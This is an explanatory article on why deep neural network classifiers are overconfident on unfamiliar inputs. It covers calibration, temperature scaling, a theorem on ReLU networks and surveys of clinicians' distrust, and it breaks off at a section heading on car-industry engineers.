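# Knowledge awareness and epistemic uncertainty in deep classifiers: why practitioners distrust neural networks in safety-critical use

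## The argument that neural networks do not know what they do not know

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that sorts inputs, such as photographs or medical scans, into a fixed list of classes. Knowledge awareness is a classifier's ability to recognise inputs that its training has not prepared it to judge. Standard deep classifiers have no mechanism for this. They return a class for any input in the right format, often with a high confidence score, even when the input resembles nothing in the training data. Since the 1990s, engineers and researchers have argued that this gap keeps neural networks out of work where an error can injure someone, such as diagnosis or driving. Many papers now propose ways to close it.

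### What a classifier computes

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, often many millions of them. Engineers collect training examples, each an input paired with its correct class, and an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little so that the average error on those examples falls. After training the weights usually stay fixed. Given a new image, the network converts the pixel values into one score per class, and a last step, the softmax function, converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

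$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for class $k$. Suppose a network for chest X-rays has three classes, healthy, pneumonia and tuberculosis, and computes the scores 1, 4 and 0. The exponentials are about 2.7, 54.6 and 1, so the softmax outputs are 0.047, 0.936 and 0.017. The program reports pneumonia. The largest output, 0.936, is the softmax confidence.

Because the outputs for the listed classes must add up to 1, the formula leaves nothing for "none of these". *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that has learned from pictures of cats and dogs and then receives a picture of a bird. Nothing is wrong with the picture, but the network can only answer "cat" or "dog". The formula also depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −9, −6 and −10 give the same 0.936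 for pneumonia as 1, 4 and 0, so an image that fits every class badly can get the same confidence as one that fits pneumonia well. The German research organisation Fraunhofer warns in *Determining uncertainty, part 1* that such values look like probabilities but cannot simply be read as probabilities.

Whether that reading is justified depends on calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often its predictions are right. If a classifier is calibrated, nine in ten of its predictions at 0.9 confidence are correct. Calibration holds on average over a collection of inputs, and it can fail when the collection changes. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data, like the bird above or a scan from a type of machine that the training hospital never owned.

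### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data and remains even if the true class probabilities are known. For example, blur in an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia can destroy the detail that separates the disease from a healthy lung. The diagnosis is then uncertain even if pneumonia is well represented in the training data. Someone who knew exactly how often such images come from patients with pneumonia could do no better than state that frequency.

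A classifier may be given a sharp X-ray of a lung disease that was absent from its training data. A specialist could name the disease from the image, so the image contains enough information for a diagnosis. The uncertainty here is epistemic, meaning that it comes from the model's lack of knowledge about the right prediction, and more training examples could supply that knowledge.

A softmax output of 0.5 for pneumonia and 0.5 for healthy can reflect either aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the observations, or epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about which weights are right. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, modelled the two separately. They found that a large training set removes most of the epistemic uncertainty, so modelling the aleatoric part brings more benefit on familiar images. But aleatoric uncertainty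 alone could not identify inputs unlike the training data. In one of their street scenes, the network, which assigned a class to every pixel, failed to find the footpath, and only the epistemic estimate rose there. Later researchers dispute how cleanly the two kinds can be separated in practice, but the argument about knowledge awareness needs only the rough distinction and concerns epistemic uncertainty.

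### The argument step by step

Hasan, Abdar and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*, put the argument in a form that one can lay out in five steps:

1. In some uses a wrong answer costs far more than no answer.
2. Once a classifier is in service, its builders usually cannot control which inputs reach it.
3. The classifier produces a score for every input, and nothing in the output marks the inputs that its training did not prepare it for.
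4. The people who rely on it therefore cannot tell which answers to trust.
5. Experts therefore withhold approval for safety-critical use.

Hasan and colleagues want a classifier to behave like a doctor who declines to give a conclusion when an X-ray provides too little information. A rule that lets a classifier do this is called a reject option. Their third step, which is nearly true by definition, is that a trained network computes a score from any list of numbers of the right length, whether or not the score is useful.

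The last step differs from the others because it is a claim about what people do and why. In their conclusion, Hasan and colleagues write that deep networks in safety-critical applications are "still not approved by many experts due to their lack of knowledge-awareness". The sentence cites no survey and gives no count. Their review could not easily have produced a count, because it covers 76 papers that each had to use a neural network and include some mechanism for rejecting predictions. Those papers can show how researchers build reject options, but they provide little evidence about what a regulator or a hospital physicist objects to.

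The fifth step also does not follow from the fourth. An approver might accept a component whose individual errors nobody can foresee if those errors are rare enough or something else catches them, and might refuse a network with excellent knowledge-awareness for an unrelated reason. Gawlikowski and colleagues list four factors that limit the use of deep networks in safety-critical work. Two are part of the argument: the inability to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and unreliable, often overconfident uncertainty estimates. The other two are the opacity of the network's reasoning and its sensitivity to adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an input that cause a wrong answer. Gawlikowski and colleagues trace all four mainly to uncertainty in the data or in the model. This is hard to accept for opacity, because a network could flag every unfamiliar input correctly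 and still give an engineer no way to follow how it reached its other answers.

### Earlier versions

The argument predates deep learning. In 1994, Christopher Bishop wrote in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* that a key factor limiting neural networks in industry was the difficulty of demonstrating that a trained network would keep producing reliable outputs in routine use. One important potential source of error was novel inputs, which differ significantly from the training data. Bishop proposed a numerical measure of novelty and tried it on a network for monitoring oil flow in pipelines. His version is more careful than later ones because it concerns what engineers can demonstrate about a network's reliability. Novelty matters in his account because it can undermine that demonstration. By 2023, people making the argument were describing the obstacle as a property of the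 network itself.

Kush Varshney of IBM gave the argument a definition of safety to stand on. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) took from general engineering the idea that safety means minimising two things, the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes severe enough to count as harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, worked out the difference. Risk is the expected cost of an outcome when its probability distribution is known. Epistemic uncertainty covers the cases where the distribution itself is unknown, or only partly known. Ordinary training deals with the first by choosing the function $h$ that makes the average loss over $m$ examples small:

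$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

where $L$ measures how far the prediction $h(x_i)$ lies from the true answer $y_i$. Varshney and Alemzadeh point to several things that this average leaves out. The examples may come from a different distribution than the one the system meets in use. Even when they come from the right one, rare kinds of input may be missing altogether, and there the function's behaviour depends on the assumptions built into its design, with no data to correct them. And an average describes the long run, whereas a system that makes only a few predictions may do much worse than the average on those few.

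Varshney and Alemzadeh recommended the reject option as a "safe fail", the machine-learning counterpart of an electrical fuse, but saw a problem with using low confidence to trigger it. Classifiers typically report low confidence near the decision boundary, the line where the predicted class changes. In a region with no training examples, the position of that line is a guess, so distance from it means very little. They therefore proposed sending any rare combination of features to a person, whatever the confidence score. They also called for interpretable models and the removal of features with no causal link to the outcome, and acknowledged that applications with very large training and test sets have little epistemic uncertainty.

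In May 2016 a Tesla Model S using its Autopilot driver-assistance system struck the side of a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, and passed underneath it, killing the driver. Kendall and Gal attribute the crash to a perception system that confused the white side of the trailer with bright sky, and suggest that a system able to assign high uncertainty to this error would likely have avoided disaster. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, however, gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the inattention of a car driver who relied too much on the automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage for long periods. *Fatal Tesla Autopilot crash due to 'over-reliance on automation, lack of safeguards'*, an article on the car site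 CarAdvice, reported that the Board also found Autopilot had functioned as programmed, because it had not been designed to recognise a crossing truck. An uncertainty estimate could have helped only if the system had been looking for such trucks and had some safe response ready. The crash shows that errors can be fatal, but it is rather poor evidence that a missing uncertainty estimate was to blame.

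### Knowledge as justified belief

Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, use epistemology, the philosophical theory of knowledge, to define what it would mean for a classifier to "know" something. On the classical account, which goes back to Plato, a person knows a proposition when it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Virani and colleagues treat the network's predicted class as the belief. They drop the truth condition, since nobody can check it while the classifier is running, and focus on justification.

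The usual justification for relying on a classifier is its high accuracy on test data. Virani and colleagues object that this vouches for the classifier in general and for no prediction in particular. They look for evidence about the single input in the training examples nearest to it. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, its activations, and one can measure the distance between the activations of two inputs. For a new input $x$, the support in layer $i$ is the set of labels on the training examples that fall in a neighbourhood of $x$ there:

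$$S_i(x) = \{\, y_n : \lVert a_i(x_n) - a_i(x) \rVert \le \varepsilon_i \,\}$$

Here $x_n$ is a training example with the label $y_n$, $a_i$ gives the activations of layer $i$, and the neighbourhood is everything within a fixed radius $\varepsilon_i$. Another version takes a fixed number of nearest examples, however far away they are. The justification is the union of the supports from a few chosen layers, but it is empty if any of those supports is empty.

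The method then compares the justification with the prediction. If the network predicts pneumonia and every neighbour in every chosen layer has that label, the verdict is "I know". If some neighbours are pneumonia cases and others are healthy, it is "I may know". If a chosen layer contains no neighbours, or if none of the neighbours has the predicted label, it is "I don't know". Virani and colleagues prefer to combine a layer near the input with one near the output. An adversarial change can place an image among examples of the wrong class in the last layer while its neighbours near the input still have the right label, and the disagreement between the layers reveals that the prediction is unreliable.

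The experiments compared the neighbourhood test with the simpler rule of accepting a prediction whenever its softmax confidence passes a threshold. On unaltered images of German traffic signs, where the network was 97.4% accurate, the fixed-radius version gave "I know" for 48.8% of the images and was right on 99.9% of those. The network was also right on 95% of the remaining images, so the test turned away many correct predictions. It was more useful on adversarially altered signs, where the softmax threshold still accepted 63.1% of the images, with 6.4% accuracy, and the neighbourhood test accepted 14%. The difference was larger on handwritten digits, where the threshold accepted 85.1% of the altered images and the neighbourhood test accepted almost none.

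Only 1.5% of the predictions in that 14% were correct, so almost every "I know" was false. Without the truth condition, an "I know" verdict means only that similar-looking evidence exists, and similarity can mislead. Virani and colleagues say their most crucial challenge is that distance between lists of pixel values, or between activations in early layers, often fails to track similarity of meaning. The search for neighbours also becomes impractical in the large layers of modern networks. They class "I may know" as a degree of epistemic uncertainty, but it will often pick out inputs on which two classes overlap, where the uncertainty is aleatoric, as with the blurred X-ray.

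### The Epistemic AI position

Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), of Oxford Brookes University, make the strongest current statement of this argument in *Position*. They argue that no repair to existing training will be enough and that the field needs a new paradigm, which they call Epistemic AI. Under this paradigm, a model should start from complete ignorance, with every outcome possible, and reduce that ignorance only as far as the limited evidence warrants. Manchingal's doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), shares Hasan and colleagues' premise that an inability to manage uncertainty hinders deployment in safety-critical domains.

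The main reason Manchingal and Cuzzolin give is that a single probability distribution cannot express ignorance. A gambler who has watched one roulette wheel for ten thousand spins and found it fair may give every number equal odds, and may do the same for a wheel he has never seen. The odds alone do not show which wheel he knows. Manchingal and Cuzzolin would have the model output a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. The set would be very narrow for the familiar wheel and wide for the unfamiliar one, and its width measures the epistemic uncertainty. In a clinic, a model unsure of its own estimate could report that the chance of pneumonia is between 0.1 and 0.9, rather than simply 0.5.

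Manchingal and Cuzzolin extend the complaint to Bayesian networks, which hold a range of plausible weights and so produce a range of predictions, arguing that averaging those predictions into one loses the information about uncertainty. This is a fair criticism of the averaging but less fair to the Bayesian approach itself, since the range exists before anyone averages it. They also make an exception for models that place probabilities on probabilities.

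Manchingal and Cuzzolin illustrate overconfidence with two photographs, of a pelican and a pug, from a collection assembled because standard networks fail on it. A standard network misclassified both, with confidences of 86.9% and 94.95%. The uncertainty-aware network also got both wrong, but with confidences of 32.93% and 3.96%. Two pictures don't measure how often this happens. For measurement, Manchingal and Cuzzolin cite experiments in which networks with set-valued outputs beat established uncertainty methods on standard image benchmarks. They concede that such outputs require more computation, that the usual metrics do not directly apply to them, and that nobody yet knows whether they will scale to the largest models.

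The argument combines four claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The first is that deep classifiers are overconfident about inputs unlike their training data, which can be tested mathematically and experimentally. The second is that this overconfidence is why practitioners distrust them, which can be tested by asking practitioners and examining accidents. The third is that the distrust blocks approval, which depends on what regulators require and why they refuse. The fourth is that the proposed methods solve the problem. A method could lower confidence on unfamiliar photographs in a benchmark and still not give an approver what Bishop found missing in 1994, a demonstration that the outputs will stay reliable in routine use.

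## Why a trained classifier is confident about inputs it has never seen

Training raises a classifier's confidence on its training examples but does nothing to limit it on other inputs. This once made classifiers seriously overconfident on familiar inputs, but engineers can now mostly correct that, and some recent networks do not have the problem. Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs is harder to correct. A classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input because the input lies far from all the training data, where the classifier's outputs keep growing, or because it resembles a known class closely enough to produce the same outputs. A well-known theorem covers only the first case.

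### What training rewards

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one training example it is

$$L = -\ln p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the softmax output for the correct class. In the earlier chest X-ray example, the scores, which researchers call logits, were 4 for pneumonia, 1 for healthy and 0 for tuberculosis, and the softmax confidence was 0.936. If pneumonia is correct, the loss is 0.066. If training adjusts the weights so that all three logits double, to (8, 2, 0), the output rises to 0.997 and the loss falls to 0.003. The network had the right class already and gains no accuracy from the change. No finite logits bring the loss all the way to zero, so larger ones can always reduce it a little further.

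*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) points out that, with unlimited data, cross-entropy is lowest for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose that 70% of a large group of blurred X-rays come from patients with pneumonia, and that the network cannot tell the images apart. Its average loss is lowest when it gives pneumonia the correct probability, 0.7. But a large network trained on only a few hundred such images can tell them apart by their specks of noise. It can memorise each image's label and push its confidence in that label towards 1. The network is still highly confident about new blurred X-rays, but their specks are different, so it is right at most about 70% of the time.

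Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed something similar in a 110-layer ResNet, a common type of image network, trained to sort small photographs into the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset. Late in training, the network began to overfit the cross-entropy loss and assign worse probabilities, even as its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%. An engineer who keeps the most accurate version of such a network will therefore tend to keep an overconfident one.

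The same pattern appears in networks that are not classifiers. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs and assign a confidence to each pixel. When the researchers brought the confidence component to the optimum of its training loss, it was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on held-out frames, and longer training did not fix this.

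Overfitting may not be the whole explanation. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that large networks can fit their training data perfectly without losing accuracy on new data. In logistic regression, a simpler model that theorists can analyse, calibration does not steadily improve or worsen as the number of parameters grows.

The loss contains no term for inputs unlike the training examples. Two networks that give the same outputs for every training picture of cats and dogs have the same loss, even if one assigns a picture of a bird a probability of 0.5 for "cat" and the other assigns it 0.999. Training therefore does not favor the more cautious network.

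### Overconfidence on familiar data

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort a classifier's test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

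Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions. One bin contains 600 with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 90% are right. Another contains 400 with an average confidence of 0.70, of which 60% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7%. Because the formula takes absolute values, a network that is underconfident by the same amounts would also have an error of 7%. The result also depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and Minderer and colleagues warn that the usual estimates can be strongly biased.

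Guo and colleagues applied this measure to networks for six image datasets and four text datasets. Most had calibration errors between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, the 110-layer ResNet reached 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet, an older, smaller and less accurate network. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were those trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation, but the pattern fits the mechanism above, since a larger network with less restraint on its weights can more easily enlarge its logits. The common statement that modern neural networks are overconfident originates from these results, which come from networks that are now about ten years old.

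Guo and colleagues also popularised the simplest repair, temperature scaling. After training, the engineer divides all logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits (4, 1, 0), the confidence is 0.936 at temperature 1 and 0.736 at temperature 2. Temperature scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so it changes neither the predictions nor the accuracy. The engineer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled examples the network did not train on. Training on this same loss produced the overconfidence, but fitting a single number leaves little room to memorise noise. On the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

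Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature always increases a classifier's uncertainty, as measured by the entropy of its outputs. They also describe how temperature scaling can make a network more confident instead of less. If the network makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, which can easily happen when there are few of them, the temperature that fits those examples best is zero. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

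Newer networks need less temperature scaling to correct overconfidence, or need it to correct underconfidence instead. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet, a benchmark of web photographs in 1,000 classes. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than earlier networks, including the Vision Transformer, which adapts a design first made for language. The amount of pretraining on other large image collections did not explain the improvement. After temperature scaling, one ResNet-based model had a calibration error between 1.82% and 1.85%, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters more.

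Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested a later generation of networks in *Beyond Overconfidence* and found them underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of ImageNet test images correctly, but its confidence was systematically too low. The table gives some of the calibration errors for the older and newer networks. The two research groups formed their bins differently, so small differences between their figures mean little.

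| Network and dataset | Source | Calibration error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Guo and colleagues | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 9.4% (underconfident) | 1.6% |

The studies by Hekler and colleagues and by Minderer and colleagues agree that large pretrained models classifying everyday photographs have become less overconfident on familiar data, and that some are now underconfident. Hekler and colleagues nevertheless present their result as contradicting Minderer and colleagues, who had found that accuracy and calibration improved together.

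The ImageNet results do not carry over to medicine. When Hekler and colleagues adapted pretrained networks to breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays, the ranking changed, and convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were better calibrated than transformers on all four. Temperature scaling worked about as well on the skin images as on photographs but helped less on the other three. These datasets are much smaller than ImageNet, and one has only 780 images. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a standard ResNet trained from scratch to find tumours in prostate tissue. On patients the network had not seen, its calibration error was 11% on ordinary stained slides and 16% on infrared images of the same tissue. A hospital engineer is more likely to face errors like these than the ones measured on ImageNet.

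Mattei and Loureiro summarise evidence that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning make their calibration worse. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) asked models that process both images and text to state their confidence in words. Most of the models without specific training in visual reasoning were systematically overconfident, with calibration errors above 25% in the majority of settings. The study is weak evidence about any current classifier because it tested models of the GPT-4.1 generation and measured confidence stated in words, not softmax outputs.

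### Inputs far from all training data

A calibrated network can still be far too confident about inputs that were not in its test set. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this is unavoidable for one large class of networks.

The theorem concerns networks built with the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Everything else in such a network is weighted addition or an operation equally simple, such as taking the largest of several values. The network as a whole is therefore piecewise linear. If a network has a single input, the graph of each logit is a chain of straight segments joined at kinks. With many inputs, the space of possible inputs divides into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within region $r$ the logits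 are

$$f(x) = V^r x + a^r$$

for some fixed matrix $V^r$ and vector $a^r$.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line that leaves one never comes back to it. As there are finitely many, the line must at some point enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, every logit is a straight-line function of $\alpha$. Let $k$ be the class whose logit has the steepest upward slope, and let $v_k$ be its row in the matrix. The softmax output for class $k$ is then

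$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{\alpha \langle v_l - v_k,\, x\rangle + a_l - a_k}}$$

The slope of class $k$ is larger than every other slope, so each exponent falls without limit as $\alpha$ grows. The sum goes to zero, so the confidence goes to 1.

In a two-class network with logits $(2a, 0)$, where $a$ measures distance along some direction, confidence rises quickly as $a$ grows. At $a = 1$, say among the training examples, the confidence is 0.881. At $a = 3$ it is 0.9975, and at $a = 10$, where there may be no data at all, it is above 0.99999999. Nothing the network learned supports the last figure, which comes from extending a linear function beyond the training examples.

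The result of Hein and colleagues requires three conditions. First, the network must be piecewise linear, which covers ReLU networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. Second, no two classes may have identical rows in $V^r$, because their logits would then never separate. Ordinarily trained networks rarely violate this condition. Third, the direction must not be one of the rare ones along which the logits of two classes tie for the steepest slope.

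The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit, a condition that people who cite it often leave out. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an image multiplied by 1,000 is no longer a valid image. The theorem therefore proves nothing directly about images, and the evidence for them has to come from experiments. Laboratory values have no such ceiling, and one entered in the wrong unit may be a thousand times too large.

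Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries, the median factor was 8.1. When they forced the results back into the valid range of pixel values, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of them. The effect was milder on unaltered images. The same network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed noise. Confidence falls on unfamiliar images, but not by enough to separate them from familiar ones. A threshold that accepted 95% of the network's own test images would have let through 78% of the house numbers.

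Temperature scaling does not help with inputs far from the training data. At $a = 10$, the example network has the logits (20, 0). A temperature of 2 turns them into (10, 0), and the confidence is still 0.99995. Temperature only stretches the scale, so the network now reaches at $a = 20$ the confidence it had before at $a = 10$. A temperature of 20 would lower the confidence at $a = 10$ to 0.73, but it would also lower the confidence at $a = 1$ to 0.52. The network would then have low confidence on its own training examples and still have higher confidence on the input far from them. The method also cannot find such a temperature, because the examples used to choose it come from familiar data.

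Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can remove the problem. They show that an older design, the radial basis function network, gives every class nearly equal confidence far from the data, because its logits shrink as the distance to training examples grows. They also trained ReLU networks to give low confidence on noise. This raised the median factor for the CIFAR-10 network from 8.1 to 45.3, but the theorem still applies to these networks. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) showed for two-class problems that a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps confidence far from the data below a limit less than 1. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reviews the methods that grew from this idea.

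Many current networks do not use the ReLU, and it is unclear how much of the theorem applies to them. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the theorem does not automatically extend to smooth functions. The paper measured a network that uses the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The network diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other.

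Layer normalisation makes more of a difference. It is a standard part of transformers that rescales the activations in a layer to a common mean and spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such layer keeps a trained network's expected output bounded at any distance from the data. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to predict numbers with a squared-error loss. In small experiments with ordinary networks, outputs levelled off away from the data when the network had the layer, and otherwise continued the trend at the data's edge. If the same holds for classifiers, their confidence far from the data would level off below 1, but it could still be very high, since a gap of 7 between two logits gives a confidence of 0.999.

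### Near misses

A chest X-ray of a lung disease absent from the training data has pixel values in the normal range, unlike noise multiplied by eight, and most of the picture looks like any other chest X-ray. The theorem does not cover it, and a network with bounded outputs could be just as confident about it.

Researchers distinguish near and far out-of-distribution inputs, though they draw the line case by case. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) provides benchmarks of both kinds for medical images. For a classifier of surgical instruments in gallbladder operations, the near inputs include video of similar operations with different instruments, and the far inputs include microscope video of cataract surgery. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, notes that near inputs are still substantially harder to detect and that standard benchmarks contain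 too few of them.

A network is confident on near misses because training favours features that separate the listed classes from each other. If a cloudy patch is enough to separate pneumonia from a healthy lung, the network may learn little else about pneumonia, and a new disease that also causes cloudy patches will then get much the same logits. In the two-class example, the new disease would fall at $a = 1$ or $a = 3$, among the real pneumonia cases. Any formula that uses only the logits gives two inputs with identical logits the same score, whatever the temperature.

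Dietterich and Guyer proposed a general version of this idea, the familiarity hypothesis, in 2022. According to *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024), the hypothesis is that networks recognise unfamiliar images mainly by the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all by the presence of new ones. In that paper's experiments, unfamiliar photographs that were shrunk to fit, which preserved their overall structure, were harder to detect than cropped ones. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) concludes from the hypothesis that detectors relying on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies that are new only in ways the network does not encode.

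The network may still contain some of the missing information. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that training assigns small weights to features that do not help separate the known classes, though these features would often have helped separate known classes from unknown ones. Their detector improved when it used the features both before and after the last layer's weights shrank them. This is encouraging for the design of better uncertainty estimates, but this method cannot recover information that earlier layers never computed.

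The prostate study by Oh and colleagues is an example of that worse situation. An infrared image records how strongly tissue absorbs light at ten wavelengths, which indicates its chemistry, and it contains nearly everything that a stained slide shows. Yet networks trained on infrared images were 76% accurate, compared with 84% for networks trained on stained slides. Oh and colleagues traced this to the chemical signal, which was easy to learn and good enough to classify most training examples, so the networks hardly learned the shapes and textures of the tissue. When the researchers replaced each infrared image with its average spectrum, removing all spatial detail, and retrained the networks, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. When they did the same with stained slides, it fell by more than 20 points.

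Unusual cases in this field often differ from common ones in structure, such as the form of the glands, while their colour and chemistry look normal. If a network ignores structure, its features and logits contain almost no trace of the difference. Oh and colleagues tested 11 estimators of epistemic uncertainty by discarding the cases each rated most uncertain and checking the calibration of the rest. All 11 worked less well on infrared images than on stained slides. They suggest that missing structural information probably explains this, which they did not test separately but which fits the rest of their evidence.

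Chest X-rays provide a similar case. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested networks on X-rays from a dataset they had not been trained on and mapped which parts of each image most affected the output. One network's confident detections of a collapsed lung depended mainly on the upper right lung, both when they were correct and when the patient's lungs had not collapsed.

Resemblance to the training data explains some confident errors, but not all. The network that Hein and colleagues trained on handwritten digits became less confident as inputs looked less like digits, with an average confidence of 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.46 on noise. But their CIFAR-10 network was more confident about noise than about photographs of other objects. Language models used as classifiers also remain partly confident about inputs that resemble their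 classes but belong to none of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) gave four models plausible descriptions of symptoms, such as migraine, that fit none of the six available classes. The probabilities taken from the models' logits had an entropy between 1.0 and 2.1 bits, where 1 bit corresponds to an even split between two classes and 2.58 bits to complete doubt among all six.

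## What practitioners say they distrust, and what accidents show

Doctors, engineers and aviation staff surveyed about what they distrust in neural networks mention opaque reasoning, false alarms and the question of who takes the blame for an error more often than uncertainty, which few mention. None of the surveys below isolates a network's lack of knowledge awareness as the cause of distrust.

If a survey asks people directly about uncertainty, agreement shows that they recognise the concern, but not that it kept them from using a system. Free-text answers are better evidence of which concerns come to mind without prompting, though people can suffer from a problem without naming its technical cause.

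### Doctors

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked the clinicians to imagine that software had warned of an imminent cardiac arrest nobody suspected, or had ranked a patient who looked well as high risk. The clinicians repeatedly asked which measurements had driven the prediction. They also welcomed a certainty score and suggested that the software report a result only when very certain, which amounts to a reject option.

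The clinicians may not have thought of the model's confidence on their own, because the interview guide asked whether knowing it for a specific prediction would change their reaction. But the guide asked just as directly about influential measurements and similar past patients, so prompting alone cannot explain why the clinicians wanted the measurements so much and found similar patients of little use in urgent work.

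The clinicians also wanted to know where the model might perform poorly, for example because it lacked part of a patient's history. They would accept an inaccurate model if they understood why it underperformed. A good manual could meet some of this demand, but knowledge awareness would require the software itself to identify the particular patient it cannot assess.

Recent surveys of doctors show a similar order of concerns. In *ROECSG report*, a 2026 survey of 80 people working in radiation oncology, 42 described barriers in their own words. Sixteen (38%) raised transparency and explainability, 13 raised validation and quality checks, 12 raised training, 10 raised over-reliance and loss of skill, and 7 raised regulation, including liability and payment. No category concerned the software's uncertainty about its own answers. The survey recruited through a conference and a mailing list, so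 it probably reached early adopters. Of the respondents, 85% already used AI, so people evidently use the technology despite serious complaints about it.

*Implementation of AI in radiology* (Gotta, Grünewald and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 169 German doctors who refer patients to radiologists. According to the trade article *Referring physicians prioritise transparent AI in radiology*, their main concerns were opaque algorithms, responsibility and data protection. The questionnaire was structured, so the survey is weak evidence of which concerns the doctors would have raised unprompted.

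Some reasons for reluctance have nothing to do with how a network computes. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, a 2026 review of Italian research, describes a 2021 survey in which 60.3% of radiologists saw a risk to their reputation compared with other doctors, and 39% saw a risk of higher costs and workload. In *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026), the breast radiologists surveyed most often named cost as a barrier (71.5%), followed by lack of trust (63.3%) and difficulty integrating the software (62.0%). "Lack of trust" could cover almost any complaint in this section, but the radiologists also reported a specific fault, false alarms, particularly over surgical scars and harmless calcium deposits.

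Such false alarms could be a symptom of missing knowledge awareness. If the training data contained few scars, the software classified an unfamiliar kind of image without flagging it. But if the data contained many scars, and scars and tumours look alike in the images, the uncertainty is aleatoric. A radiologist sees a false alarm either way and has no reason to work out the cause. None of these surveys tested whether missing knowledge awareness causes distrust, which would require offering practitioners the same classifier with and without a working uncertainty signal and comparing how many accept it.

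### Engineers in the car industry

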